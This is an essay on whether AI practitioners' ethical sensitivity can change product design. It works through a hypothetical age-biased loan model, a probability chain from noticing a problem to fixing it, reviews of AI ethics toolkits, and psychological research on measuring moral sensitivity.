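# Ethical sensitivity in AI practitioners, and the limits of relying on individuals to change design

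## The assumption, step by step

AI ethics toolkits are sets of checklists, cards, worksheets, exercises or code that help AI practitioners find and handle ethical problems in their work. An AI practitioner is anyone whose job shapes an AI system, including engineers, data scientists, designers, researchers and product managers. Companies, universities and non-profit groups have published dozens of these toolkits, and many are based on the assumption that a practitioner who recognises an ethical problem can change what gets built. Researchers call this recognition ethical sensitivity, or moral sensitivity. It means seeing that a situation affects other people's interests and seeing what responses are possible. Whether the product then changes also depends on many other people.

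In a hypothetical case, a data scientist at a large American bank is checking a model that scores applications for personal loans. Its overall accuracy is good, but when she splits the results by age, she finds that among past borrowers who repaid in full, the model would have refused 15 per cent of those aged 62 and over and 9 per cent of those who were younger. The likely cause is an input that counts months in the current job, because a retired applicant with a steady pension scores zero on it. Replacing that input with a measure of regular income and retraining the model would take three of the four weeks left before launch and slightly reduce its accuracy.

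Five things have to happen before a retired applicant gets a different answer.

1. She notices. The overall accuracy figure hides the gap, so she finds it only if she thinks to split the results and has the data to do it.
2. She judges it serious. Six percentage points might be noise in a small sample, or another department's business, or the price of an accurate model. She has to rule these out or decide that the gap matters anyway.
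3. She raises it, which means telling a colleague, manager or client that something in the work may be wrong. A line in a notebook that nobody else opens does not count.
4. A decision-maker agrees. Agreement here means three weeks in the schedule and acceptance of a slightly less accurate model. "Good catch, let's look at it after launch" is a refusal for now.
5. The team builds the change and keeps it. Somebody has to retrain, test and release the model. Six months later a colleague who wants the lost accuracy back may restore the old input without knowing why it went.

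Ethical sensitivity covers only the first step and, on some definitions, part of the second. *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics* (2024), for example, includes in its definition both recognising an issue and attaching importance to it.

A theory of change is an account of how an action should lead to a result. In HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's guide to evaluating its own policies, a theory of change sets out all the expected steps, the assumptions behind them and the strength of the evidence for those assumptions. Many toolkits offer a rather short theory by that standard. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) found that some state outright a belief that aware individuals may be able to redirect a design, which goes from step one to step five without explaining the steps between.

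### Who decides what in a product team

The middle of the chain depends on decision rights, meaning recognised authority to approve, change, delay or stop a piece of work. Job titles vary between companies, but the British government has published a clear division of labour for its digital service teams. *What each role does in a service team* (2016, updated 2023) gives the service owner the power to decide on every part of the project. A product manager prioritises the work, comments on proposed solutions and accepts each piece when it is complete. Developers write and maintain the code, solve technical problems and advise on whether a design is feasible. *How we transformed the service owner role on the capability framework* (2025) keeps prioritisation and decision-making with the service owner and adds accountability for the service's outcomes.

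The data scientist at the bank is closest to the developers. She can build the fix and advise that it is feasible. Her product manager can move it up the list of work, and the head of personal lending, the bank's nearest equivalent to a service owner, can delay the launch.

People can also have different kinds of say in a single decision. *Decision Rights Tools*, from the management consultancy Bain, describes five roles: some people recommend, some give input, some must formally agree and can delay a recommendation that needs more work, one party decides, and others carry out the decision. In the loan case, the data scientist gives input, perhaps recommends, and later carries out whatever is decided, and noticing the problem does not give her a different role. A compliance officer may be one of those who must agree, and the head of lending decides.

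It may still give her influence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. A boss who succeeds picks the project she likes best. A boss who fails approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blind could turn out worse. The subordinate's proposal therefore decides the outcome with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If the subordinate succeeds nine times in ten and the boss half the time, this probability is 0.45. If the boss is so overloaded that she succeeds only one time in ten, it rises to 0.81. The model plausibly explains how junior experts get their way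 in organisations.

The explanation fits the loan case imperfectly. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss defers only when her aims and the subordinate's are not too far apart, and doing nothing earns both parties zero. At the bank, doing nothing means the launch goes ahead on time with the more accurate model, which is what the head of lending already wanted. She can prefer that outcome without understanding the data scientist's analysis, so superior knowledge gives the data scientist less influence than it would if she had no comfortable default.

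The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, recommends "effective challenge" of a bank's models by people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and "the organizational standing and influence to effect any change". A toolkit can give the data scientist some of the expertise, but it cannot give her standing or make her independent of the team whose launch she would be delaying.

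The guidance would give her limited help. It is not binding, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI but covers conventional credit-scoring models. It also defines model risk by adverse financial consequences, so the gap between older and younger applicants would count as a risk only if it could cost the bank money.

The law affects how much weight the six-point gap could carry with the head of lending, and the law has just changed. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, used to refer to an "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, even without intent to discriminate. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, gives 21 July 2026 as the date on which a new rule removed that test. *Trump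 Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an October announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, reports that two organisations represented by the Center have challenged the rule changes in federal court. The same gap could thus have carried more weight with the head of lending in June than in August, although the data scientist's sensitivity would have been the same.

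### The arithmetic of the chain

Because each step can happen only if the earlier ones did, the chance of a lasting change is a product of conditional probabilities. With the bar read as "given that":

P(lasting change) = P(notices) × P(judges serious | notices) × P(raises | judges serious) × P(agrees | raises) × P(builds and keeps | agrees)

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. Imagine 1,000 cases in which a model has a real problem of this sort.

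| Step | Chance, given the steps before it | Cases left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner notices | 0.4 | 400 |
| Judges it serious | 0.8 | 320 |
| Raises it | 0.5 | 160 |
| Decision-maker agrees | 0.25 | 40 |
| Team builds the change and keeps it | 0.8 | 32 |

Multiplying the five figures gives 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.032, or about one problem in thirty, even though none of them is especially pessimistic on its own.

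Suppose a toolkit fully achieves its most direct aim, and practitioners notice every problem. The first figure rises from 0.4 to 1 and the result rises to 0.08, two and a half times what it was, but 920 problems in 1,000 still reach the public. If noticing stays at 0.4 and the fourth figure, the decision-maker's agreement, rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the result is 0.096. That is a larger gain than perfect noticing produces, even though the fourth step is still imperfect.

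A harder test of the toolkit idea is to assume that practitioners notice every problem, judge each one correctly and raise it. The last two steps still depend largely on other people, and multiplying their success rates gives 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so four problems in five would remain.

If the practitioner can make the decision herself, she has nobody to persuade, so steps three and four drop out and the chance becomes 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256, eight times the original figure. A toolkit written for developers as the people who decide implicitly assumes this shorter chain. The assumption is right for some choices. A data scientist may well be free to pick which tests to run or how to clean a column of data, and there noticing a problem gets her much of the way to fixing it. The assumption is much less likely to hold for a launch date.

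This doesn't prove that toolkits target the wrong step, because the ranking depends on the invented inputs. Making a step certain divides the chain's overall probability by that step's current probability, so the gain is largest for the least likely step. If practitioners noticed only one problem in twenty, the overall probability would start at 0.004. Perfect noticing would raise it to 0.08, while tripling the decision-maker's probability of agreeing would raise it only to 0.012. There is good reason to spend the money on sensitivity if practitioners mostly miss these problems and managers mostly listen, but not if the reverse is true. Ethical argument can't settle which is the case, because it is a factual question about organisations.

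Improving one step also makes improving the others more valuable. On the original figures, perfect noticing alone adds 0.048 and better agreement alone adds 0.064. Doing both raises the result to 0.24, a gain of 0.208, nearly twice the sum of the separate gains. Training people to notice problems is therefore most valuable in a company where somebody will act on what they notice.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

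The sums above change one figure and hold the others fixed, but real interventions rarely change only one. A practitioner who notices a problem sooner may be asking for a change that takes less work. Had the data scientist found the employment input at the design stage, replacing it might have taken an afternoon, and the head of lending would have had little reason to refuse. A toolkit may also help her win agreement by giving her a measurement and a recognised name for the problem. Even a small effect on agreement would matter. With noticing already perfect, agreement has to rise only from 0.25 to 0.30 for the result to reach 0.096, the same result as tripling agreement alone. The simple product leaves out these effects, which are probably the best case for toolkits.

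There are spillovers in the other direction too. People who expect a refusal may not speak up, so a more receptive decision-maker could increase the number of concerns that reach her. If raising agreement to 0.75 also moved the third step from 0.5 to 0.7, the result would be about 0.134. This is consistent with Aghion and Tirole's theory, in which a subordinate whose aims diverge sharply from the boss's may share less information because the boss has the formal authority to use it against the subordinate's wishes.

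Better noticing might also lower some of the later figures. Some of the problems people miss today will presumably be smaller or harder to prove than the ones they catch, so practitioners may judge fewer of them serious. Managers with more concerns to review may also approve a smaller share. The 600 extra cases from perfect noticing would then get through the later steps less often than the 400 already noticed, and 0.08 would be too high.

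The chain is simplified in other ways. It includes only one attempt to raise each concern, but a practitioner who is refused can try again later with an ally, or after a customer complains. It includes only one practitioner, though several people may notice the same problem. It also leaves out the possibility that the concern is mistaken. A decision-maker who rejects a mistaken concern has done nothing wrong, so a high rate of agreement is not good in itself.

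The size of each step in real organisations is an empirical question, and it may differ between a start-up and a bank, or between a small bug and an objection to the whole product. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) collected 161 empirical studies of practitioners. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of them, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Interviews are good at showing where a concern stopped and why the person thinks it stopped there, but they are a poor source for the kind of number that would go in the table.

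## What AI ethics toolkits ask individuals to do

Toolkit makers rarely write out a chain of steps, but their instructions show who they expect to act and what they expect to happen next. Wong and colleagues studied those instructions in 27 toolkits. In May and June 2021 they followed references in earlier surveys, then searched Google as a practitioner might, with phrases such as "AI ethics toolkit" and "values design toolkit". They found 57 candidates and dropped 30. Nine covered systems other than AI or were for classroom use. Eleven were advocacy or information material, professional courses, or products they could not see enough of, some of them behind a paywall. Seven seemed to have few users, two were mainly academic papers, and one was not in English.

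The three researchers had no direct figures on use, so they checked whether practitioners listed a toolkit among their resources, how high it ranked in search results and whether outside programmers contributed to its code. One of them also worked in industry and knew something about what teams there used. They wanted a varied sample and tended to leave out toolkits similar to ones they already had. Somebody probably used each of the 27 toolkits they chose, but the sample may not contain different kinds of toolkit in the same proportions as the whole field.

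The three researchers read the toolkits in two rounds. In the first, they recorded who had made each toolkit, its audience and its goals. In the second, each took a third of the toolkits and pulled out passages about values, the people involved, the work required and the organisation around it. They then sorted the passages into themes together. This is a normal way to do interpretive research, but when the paper reports that something is missing from a toolkit, the finding depends heavily on one person's reading of that toolkit.

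Technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, helped produce 16 of the 27 toolkits. Universities and non-profit organisations contributed to six each. The most common audiences were developers and data scientists, with six toolkits each, and designers, with five. Only two toolkits were for managers, and one was for executive leadership. Most of the toolkits are therefore for people in roughly the same position as the data scientist at the bank.

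### Reflection, conversation and outside pressure

Many of the toolkits begin with an individual stopping to think. Deon, a small command-line program from the organisation DrivenData, adds an editable ethics checklist to a data project. The default questions include whether human subjects gave informed consent by actively opting in, and whether the team has considered bias in how it collected the data. DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* describes the aim as giving reminders to "the developers that have influence over how data science gets done".

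Wong and colleagues quote this phrase as an example of the belief that individual data scientists have such influence, a belief they suspect is at odds with how power works in organisations. The phrase is ambiguous, since it could refer to developers in general or only to those who do have influence. The first reading is fair for small technical choices but not for larger ones, as the two sample questions show. A data scientist can check her data for collection bias on her own. But if people never opted in, she needs somebody else to change the sign-up page, and perhaps to throw away data that the company has paid for.

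The technology site Packt Hub quotes the makers of the Deon checklist as saying that it is "not up to data scientists alone" to choose the ethical course, and that they want the checklist to prompt conversations. DrivenData's *Data ethics in the real world* pairs the checklist's questions with real cases, good and bad, to show where a discussion might have corrected a project's course.

Other toolkits rely on discussion among the whole team. The AI Ethics Cards from the design agency IDEO include a Pause flag and say that all team members "should be empowered to trust their instincts and raise this ..." whenever a feature does not feel human-centred. The cards add that there "is a good chance someone else is having similar thoughts" and that talking will help to align the team.

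A pack of cards can't give team members the authority to stop work. If the head of lending has agreed that any team member may do so, they can use the flag to stop work. Without that agreement, the flag only raises a concern, and the launch date doesn't change. The phrase "should be empowered" leaves open who should grant this authority. Wong and colleagues also see a social difficulty, because the method relies on the team being able to agree and may offer too little support to someone who disagrees with everyone else and feels pressure to keep quiet.

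The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit doesn't rely on developers to be ethically sensitive. The American Civil Liberties Union of Washington and two partner groups made it for community groups that campaign about automated decision systems. It supplies questions to put to policymakers and to the companies that sell such systems. A resident might ask a city council how it tested a system before buying it. Such questions reach people with a say over the purchase, though those people still have to be willing to listen. The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit is for those who might receive such questions, specifically government agencies under growing pressure from the public, the media and universities to be open about their algorithms.

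### The help that is missing

Wong and colleagues' main finding is a mismatch between the work toolkits call for and the help they give. The documentation of several toolkits describes fairness as both a social and a technical problem, and urges teams to involve advocates, business staff or the people a system affects, but most of the toolkits' contents are technical and suit developers and data scientists. For example, the instructions for Microsoft's Harms Modeling exercise recommend working with business decision-makers, but give developers little guidance on how to get them to take part or what to do if they disagree. Microsoft's Community Jury, a session with people whom a product affects, calls for a "neutral" user researcher without explaining what neutrality would involve.

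At least one guide, *Responsible AI in Consumer Enterprise* from the company integrate.ai, mentions hierarchy: "executives should set the right incentives and arbitrate stalemates". Wong and colleagues read this as a sign that some toolkits leave a company's priorities as they are, but it is also a fairly realistic description of who makes decisions.

Of the 27 toolkits, only Design Ethically included resources for workplace organising. Its maker, Kat Zhou, was the only individual technology worker among the toolkits' makers. It isn't very surprising that the others lacked these resources, since companies made 16 of the toolkits and few employers would publish a guide to help workers put pressure on them.

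Wong and colleagues recommend three changes to AI ethics toolkits. Toolkits should support non-technical work, for instance with methods from social research and ways of identifying whom a system affects. They should help users work with people from other backgrounds, which may be as basic as explaining a fairness measure to someone unfamiliar with it. They should also treat AI ethics as a problem for collective action. That could include help with making a case to senior managers, exercises for mapping who holds power in an organisation, and support for unions or walkouts.

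The authors suggest that practitioners present ethical concerns as business risks, which may get them a hearing. But they are wary of this approach because business priorities may then displace the ethical aim. The data scientist at the bank would face this problem if she relied on the Federal Reserve's guidance, which defines risk in financial terms.

These findings come from reading documents. Only studies of people using the toolkits can show whether a more sophisticated theory of change makes a toolkit more likely to be used or to improve products. The corpus is also five years old, and at least one toolkit changed soon after it was collected. Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, had added explanations of social science concepts to its user guide before the paper was published.

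A more basic objection is that a toolkit may be one aid among several. IBM's AI Fairness 360 is a code library for measuring and reducing bias, and according to its documentation, the metrics do not capture everything that fairness involves. It seems harsh to fault it for not covering office politics as well. A company could pair it with a review board that has the power to stop a launch, and the toolkit would then have to cover only the first step or two. The omissions may be a sensible division of labour in a company that has other aids, but if a company downloads a toolkit and does nothing else, the practitioner has to supply everything the toolkit leaves out.

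### Gathering people instead of tools

Tomasz Hollanek, who studies AI ethics and design at the University of Cambridge, examined earlier reviews of toolkits in *The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits* (2024). He concluded that most toolkits rest on a reductionist idea of ethics, which limits their capacity to bring about change. In *The Role of Designers in AI Ethics with Tomasz Hollanek*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, he says that toolkits omit some values, such as environmental sustainability, and turn ethics into a list of actions to complete. He also says that when toolkits borrow a more demanding method such as participatory design, in which the people affected help to shape a product, they strip away its context, so a company can look responsible without changing how it builds things.

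The claim that toolkits change little because their idea of ethics is narrow is an argument rather than a measured finding. Another possible explanation is that few people use them, since an unused toolkit has no effect whatever its idea of ethics. Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice*, report that industry rarely, if ever, uses such toolkits. Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, found evidence of recent use for only six of the 21 toolkits they checked.

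The alternatives that Hollanek favours draw on feminist theory and on critical design, a school that uses friction to make people stop and question a product. He says these toolkits gather "people, not tools". They prompt designers to meet affected communities and civil society groups, and help them plan the meeting so that the more powerful side doesn't just extract what it wants. The designer's own sensitivity matters less because she starts by accepting that some things lie outside her experience. A retired applicant might have quickly spotted the problem with the bank's employment question. But the applicant, like the data scientist, has no right to delay the launch unless the bank gives her one.

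Hollanek and colleagues tried to put the critique into practice. Academics in Britain and an AI company in Italy spent about a year and a half building a free web toolkit for the European Union's AI Act, a law that places extra duties on providers of high-risk systems. The toolkit is mainly for product managers, because they work across all parts of a project, and it covers business decisions as well as design. One of its seven sections asks teams to examine the problem they want to solve and consider an "exit-door", the option of not using AI at all. Its builders hold that ethical expertise emerges between people with different kinds of knowledge, so a single consultant is not enough, and each task includes advice on who should take part. They chose colours instead of tick marks to show progress, so that users would not think a subject was closed.

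The toolkit is aimed at product managers, who set priorities and are therefore closer to the decision. Its option to abandon a project is harder to use. A product manager whose job is to deliver a loan model is poorly placed to conclude that the bank shouldn't have one, and users can skip anything the law doesn't require. The toolkit's developers tested its usability and fit with existing work in three sessions with 74 people, but those sessions could not show whether a real team would abandon a project.

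### A training framework from October 2026

Newer material gives more attention to what to do after noticing a problem. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, describe a three-hour course in which small groups spend 90 minutes on a realistic case and then compare their answers. The groups look for ethical issues and match each one to one of the seven requirements in the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which include human oversight, privacy, fairness and accountability. They then choose measures to address each issue and, if time allows, look for conflicts between requirements.

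A checklist helps identify issues. The version for designers has 21 questions, three for each requirement. One is whether a human supervisor can override the system. Groups then choose measures from a Portfolio of 119, with a limit of eight that forces them to set priorities.

In one exercise, participants join a task force for RoboCab, a fictional self-driving taxi service. A car collecting an elderly patient blocks an ambulance at a hospital entrance for two minutes, until a remote operator moves it. Another car leaves an airport with a passenger's suitcase, which contains medication, locked in the boot, and the company files it under lost property. The task force has to identify the ethical issues in both incidents and propose improvements, such as clearer responsibilities for the remote operators.

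Critics of checklists worry that people will tick every box and believe they have done their duty. Prégent and Grinbaum reply that their checklist is deliberately incomplete and that they push groups to argue about which issues are serious. That is a fair answer for a classroom, where a trainer keeps the argument going, but a team using the checklist alone two days before a launch may just tick the boxes.

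For the loan model, the framework would help most at the start. The checklist includes questions about whether anyone monitors false positives and false negatives, and whether the system is likely to discriminate against some categories of people. Either question could lead the data scientist to split her results by age. Matching the gap to the fairness requirement would give her a recognised reason to treat it as serious. The Portfolio then includes a measure under which the identification of bias "triggers corrective action", but she can't trigger that action at the bank.

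The framework therefore helps people notice and judge ethical issues and design a change, which is only part of the last step. It may also help a little with winning agreement, because participants practise justifying their choices to other groups. They don't practise raising a concern with a manager who wants to launch on time. In RoboCab, participants are already on the task force, and nobody plays an executive who rejects their eight measures.

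An engineer cannot carry out many of the measures in the Portfolio. The Portfolio labels 61 of its 119 measures organisational, 38 technical and 20 both, so more than two-thirds need some change in how the organisation works, such as a new policy. One of these is an escalation procedure for settling disputes over who is responsible for what, so an engineer whose manager has rejected her concern would need a different procedure.

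Prégent and Grinbaum ran eleven pilot sessions between April and October 2026. Of the 432 participants, 298 were students, and only 15 attended the one session for AI researchers, engineers and developers. The trainers gathered informal feedback but did not measure what anyone had learned, and they left the effect on real designs to future work. They observed that technical experts tended to focus on one technical fault and overlook other concerns, and that beginners sometimes followed the most experienced person in the group. People who defer to seniority in a classroom seem unlikely to challenge senior colleagues at work, where more is at stake.

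Five of the sessions were for people who assess research projects for the European Commission or sit on research ethics committees. A committee member who learns to spot a problem has a more direct way to get the project changed, because the committee can usually withhold approval until that happens.

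## What ethical sensitivity is and how it is measured

Research on ethical sensitivity began in moral psychology. In the early 1980s, the American psychologist James Rest proposed that four psychological components lie behind moral behaviour: moral sensitivity, moral judgement, moral motivation and moral character. As Jordan (2007) explains in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, Rest's definition of moral sensitivity has two parts, seeing the effects on other people and seeing the possible responses.

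### One loan model, four components

The data scientist at the bank needs all four components of Rest's model. She shows sensitivity, in Rest's sense, when she sees that the bank would refuse retired people who would have repaid, and that somebody could replace the employment input, delay the launch or check those refusals by hand. Finding the six-point gap is not enough, because she could record it as a fact about the model and think no further.

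Judgement means deciding which of these responses is morally right. Rest spent much of his career on this component, and *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) describes three ways of reasoning about it. People who reason from personal interest ask what they and those close to them stand to gain or lose. People who want to maintain norms look to existing rules and authorities. Postconventional thinkers look to shared ideals that are open to scrutiny. If the data scientist reasons mostly from existing rules, she might judge the gap wrong in June 2026 and acceptable in August, after the change to Regulation B.

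Motivation means putting the moral consideration ahead of competing ones, which here include a good performance review and the goodwill of a manager who wants to launch. Character means following through, so she has to explain the analysis clearly, pick a moment when someone will listen, and try again when she is first told it can wait until after launch.

If she does all this and the head of lending still refuses, she has behaved morally in Rest's terms, but the bank launches its model unchanged. Rest's four components correspond roughly to the first three steps of the chain, from noticing to raising. They don't include the decision-maker's agreement.

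### Why one component can't stand in for another

In a 1999 book that Jordan quotes, Rest and his co-authors warned that the model's "components do not follow each other in a set temporal order", because each can feed back into the others. A launch bonus may affect whether the data scientist thinks of splitting the results by age. If she judged a similar gap to be serious last year, she will probably look for one this year, but if nobody acted on it, she may have stopped looking.

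Jordan opens with the case of the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank ruptured in rear-end collisions at more than 30 miles an hour. Ford's recall coordinator, Dennis Gioia, reviewed the evidence, including photographs of a burnt-out car in which several people had died, and voted against a recall. He later wrote that concern for human life had woken him at night when he started the job, but that the concern had faded and he had become dispassionate.

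Jordan treats this as a failure of sensitivity, but it could equally be a failure of judgement or motivation, since Gioia had seen the photographs and knew that people had died. Outsiders can't easily tell which it was. Bebeau (2008) points out in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism* that they judge the behaviour they observe and call the person unethical or unprofessional, although the fault may lie in any of the four capacities. The remedy depends on which capacity failed, because training in how to spot hazards would do little for someone who spotted the hazard but considered it less important than the cost of a recall.

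Bebeau adds that even a person with a fully developed professional identity may sometimes miss a moral problem or fail to carry out an effective response. Strength in one component doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, someone who reasons very well about moral problems but never splits the results by age won't see a disparity between age groups, so they can't reason about it.

Test scores also suggest that the components are separate abilities. Among first-year dental students, Jordan reports, sensitivity and judgement scores had a correlation of 0.51, which means that they shared about a quarter of their variation. Among students further into the course the correlation was only 0.24, too weak to distinguish from zero. (Judgement scores in turn explain only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in moral behaviour.)

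*Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Practice*, a 2026 work-in-progress paper, applies the model to engineering education. It argues that courses have mostly treated misconduct as a lack of knowledge, and have therefore improved awareness and judgement far more than intent and action. Many toolkits are open to the same criticism. The paper's argument is about what courses teach, however, and does not measure how engineers behave.

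### What happens in a test

The psychologist Muriel Bebeau worked with Rest on one of the earliest and most careful tests, the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test of 1982. A student follows a conversation between a dentist and a patient, then continues it as the dentist. An interviewer then asks why the student responded that way, how the patient is likely to react, what arguments someone could make against the response, and what the student would do in practice. Raters check the answers against a list of issues that experts have identified in the case, such as whether the patient was competent to decide, could afford the treatment and understood their own health.

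Jordan reviewed this test and 13 others, for groups ranging from auditors to television viewers. Most use a short story and an open question, but they don't all measure the same thing. Some researchers define sensitivity as recognising a moral issue and responding to it emotionally, for example with empathy. Others count only recognition, and a third group counts recognition plus how important the person thinks the issue is. If the data scientist lists the age gap among the loan model's problems but rates its importance at one out of five, she passes a test of recognition alone but does badly on one that also measures importance.

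In Henriikka Clarkeburn's 2002 Test for Ethical Sensitivity in Science, for example, students read a story about genetically modifying animals for medical research and list three issues or questions that people should discuss before making a decision. The scorer first separates ethical issues from non-ethical ones, which scientific, financial or technical data alone could settle. "Will the modified animals reliably develop the disease?" would be non-ethical, while "Is it right to breed animals that will suffer?" would be ethical. The scorer then places the student in one of three tiers. The lowest is for students who recognise no ethical issue, and the highest is for those who show an extensive understanding of the problems and of who has a stake in them.

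The rule is easy to apply to the bank. Data can answer "How much accuracy would we lose?" but can only help with "Should we refuse a pensioner because she has no job?" A scorer would find many questions of the first kind in an ordinary model review.

Researchers disagree about whether to tell people they are taking an ethics test. Bebeau's dental students knew, but Clarkeburn's science students didn't, and neither did 111 television viewers who believed they were giving opinions about TV news. After watching a report on a hit-and-run accident, those viewers mentioned on average 3.6 of the 11 ethical issues the researchers looked for, and 1.7 of the six groups with a stake in them. Jordan notes that telling people removes the first step, which is realising that the situation is a moral one. The same caution applies to ethics toolkits, because someone using a checklist already knows what kind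 of problem to look for, and their performance in the exercise may overstate what they would notice in a routine code review.

Another difficulty is that 12 of the 14 tests rely on people putting the issues into their own words. Rest and colleagues objected to this method in tests of judgement because it credits people only with what they can explain. In their Defining Issues Test, people respond to ready-made statements instead. This works badly for sensitivity, because a list of possible issues can alert people to ones they would have overlooked. Test designers therefore have to choose between prompting people in this way and missing what they notice but can't articulate.

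### How far to trust the scores

Raters usually agree. In the dental test, the correlation between raters' scores for the relevant ethical issues was 0.87. Stability over time is weaker, and only four of the research teams in Jordan's review checked it. When dental students retook the test about two weeks later, the correlation between their two scores was 0.69. The correlation was 0.65 over the same interval for a test of sensitivity to racial intolerance in schools. In Clarkeburn's study, many of the students who had no ethics teaching between the two tests improved, and many got worse. Scores like these can be useful for comparing groups, but they are weak evidence that a particular engineer is insensitive.

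The larger doubt is whether the tests measure the right thing. Researchers usually base the answer key on expert opinion or a professional code, which keeps the cases realistic but can leave out ethical issues that the profession overlooks. Gioia later observed that his decision on the Pinto was acceptable under both professional standards and the law. An answer key based only on those standards would have included no ethical issue for him to miss. AI practitioners can work without joining a professional body or accepting its code, so whoever writes a sensitivity test for them has to decide what counts as an ethical issue. An executive, a civil rights lawyer and a retired loan applicant might write different keys.

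Scores on a valid test should also fit with other things we know about people, but Jordan found inconsistent results. More professional or ethical education went with higher sensitivity in some studies and made no difference in others. Marketing researchers with formal ethics education scored lower than those without it. Second-year medical students listed the most ethical issues, and third-years did no better than first-years, even though the number of technical issues students spotted rose every year. One study of auditors counted a lower estimate of fraud risk as a sign of greater sensitivity, though many people would expect the opposite. The rationale was that a sensitive auditor would take account of favourable information about the client's ethics.

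The most consistent results concern the problem itself. People were more likely to see a moral issue when the consequences were larger or when the story involved harm. This fits a theory that the management scholar Thomas Jones proposed in 1991. He argued that issues vary in "moral intensity", which depends on things like how much harm is possible, how likely and how soon it is, how concentrated its effects are, and how close the victim is to the person acting.

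The gap in the loan model has low intensity on several of these counts. Each refusal does limited harm, the applicants are strangers to the data scientist, and she sees them only as a percentage, whereas a dentist sees the patient in person. So people who would do well on the dental test might still miss harms of this kind, and AI practitioners may need more help noticing them than other professionals do, which is an argument for the toolkits. No study in Jordan's review tested the idea on people who build AI systems.

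In 2007 there was little evidence that sensitivity changes behaviour. Jordan cites an experiment by Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick in which people who saw a dilemma about pollution as an ethical decision were more likely to cooperate than those who saw it as, for instance, a business decision. The result is encouraging, but it concerns how people frame choices they control. Jordan considered the link preliminary and wrote that failing to connect sensitivity with the fourth component would cast doubt on whether sensitivity can explain anything.

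### Sensitivity and judgement in computing students

Sensitivity might still matter indirectly, by helping people develop better judgement. In *Ethical Sensitivity*, Jagger (2011) tested this with a cohort of computing undergraduates. The students received a sensitivity score for their analysis of a dilemma. They also took the Defining Issues Test before and after ethics teaching, which measured the change in their judgement.

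On average, the students' judgement didn't improve significantly. But their ethical sensitivity had a significant effect on how their judgement developed, and it varied widely within the cohort. Jagger concluded that raising sensitivity should be an early aim of any ethics course, with extra support for students who score low.

The result is consistent with the idea that people learn little from discussing a problem they don't see, but doesn't prove it. The more sensitive students may also have been more interested in the subject, or better at writing about it, and either could have helped them on both measures. *The Problem of Teaching Ethical Theory to Computing Undergraduates*, a related paper by Jagger on the same kind of course, describes the sensitivity score as a tiered measure adapted from Bebeau's and Clarkeburn's. Jagger reports that students who understood ethical theory well also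 tended to score higher on sensitivity and judgement, but leaves open which came first. A better test would be to raise the sensitivity of a randomly chosen half of a class, then give everyone the same course.

Engineering educators have also wanted a separate measure of sensitivity. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Test of Ethical Sensitivity in Science and Engineering (TESSE)*, a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology created the test after they had problems using the second edition of the Defining Issues Test to compare methods of teaching ethics.

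### From nurses to technology teams

Writers on nursing and similar work have described ethical sensitivity as a caring response, a skill in identifying the ethical side of care, and an intuition about another person's comfort. Kathryn Weaver, Janice Morse and Carl Mitcham tried to organize these descriptions in a 2008 concept analysis, a method of working out what a term covers by comparing how different writers use it.

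Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, lists eight attributes of ethical sensitivity from their analysis. Three are part of noticing a problem: affectivity, moral perception and awakening. The other five are particularising, dividing loyalties, interpreting, justifying and reflexivity. Particularising means working out the details of the situation, and dividing loyalties means resolving conflicts between the people it affects. A nurse might have to do this when a patient, the family and a doctor disagree. The data scientist has loyalties to the loan applicants, her team and the bank that pays her.

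This notion is much broader than spotting issues in a story. Its advantage is that it resembles real work, in which people rarely notice a problem first and think about their employer later. Weaver and Morse also suggested that sensitivity may fail to develop when workers are certain what the right thing is or see a situation as purely technical. The latter could happen at the bank, where the age gap looks at first like a routine modelling fault.

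Karen Boyd and her doctoral supervisor, Katie Shilton, adapted this work to technology design. Their review came out in 2021, and Boyd's dissertation includes a version. A search for "ethical sensitivity" or "moral sensitivity" returned 17,400 papers. Boyd and Shilton kept the empirical papers that tried to measure it, followed up the references in those papers, and then removed dissertations and papers in regional or little-cited journals. This left 108 studies from 1985 to early 2020, most of them about professions such as nursing, medicine, accounting and marketing.

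They group the many attributes in this literature into three activities that a researcher can observe. *Recognition* is noticing a cue, while doing a technical task, that the task has an ethical side. *Particularisation* is working out how big the problem is, whom it affects, whose job it is and what the options are. *Judgement* is deciding what to do. In the loan case, the data scientist recognises the problem when she sees the two refusal rates side by side. She particularises it by tracing the gap to the employment input, checking the sample size and asking a compliance officer about the law. She makes a judgement when she decides to ask for three weeks.

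Of the 108 studies, 64 measured some part of particularisation, 56 recognition and 40 judgement, but only 16 covered all three. Surveys with written scenarios were the most common method. Almost every study treated sensitivity as a fixed property of an individual, whereas Boyd and Shilton see it as a skill that people can develop and teams can have.

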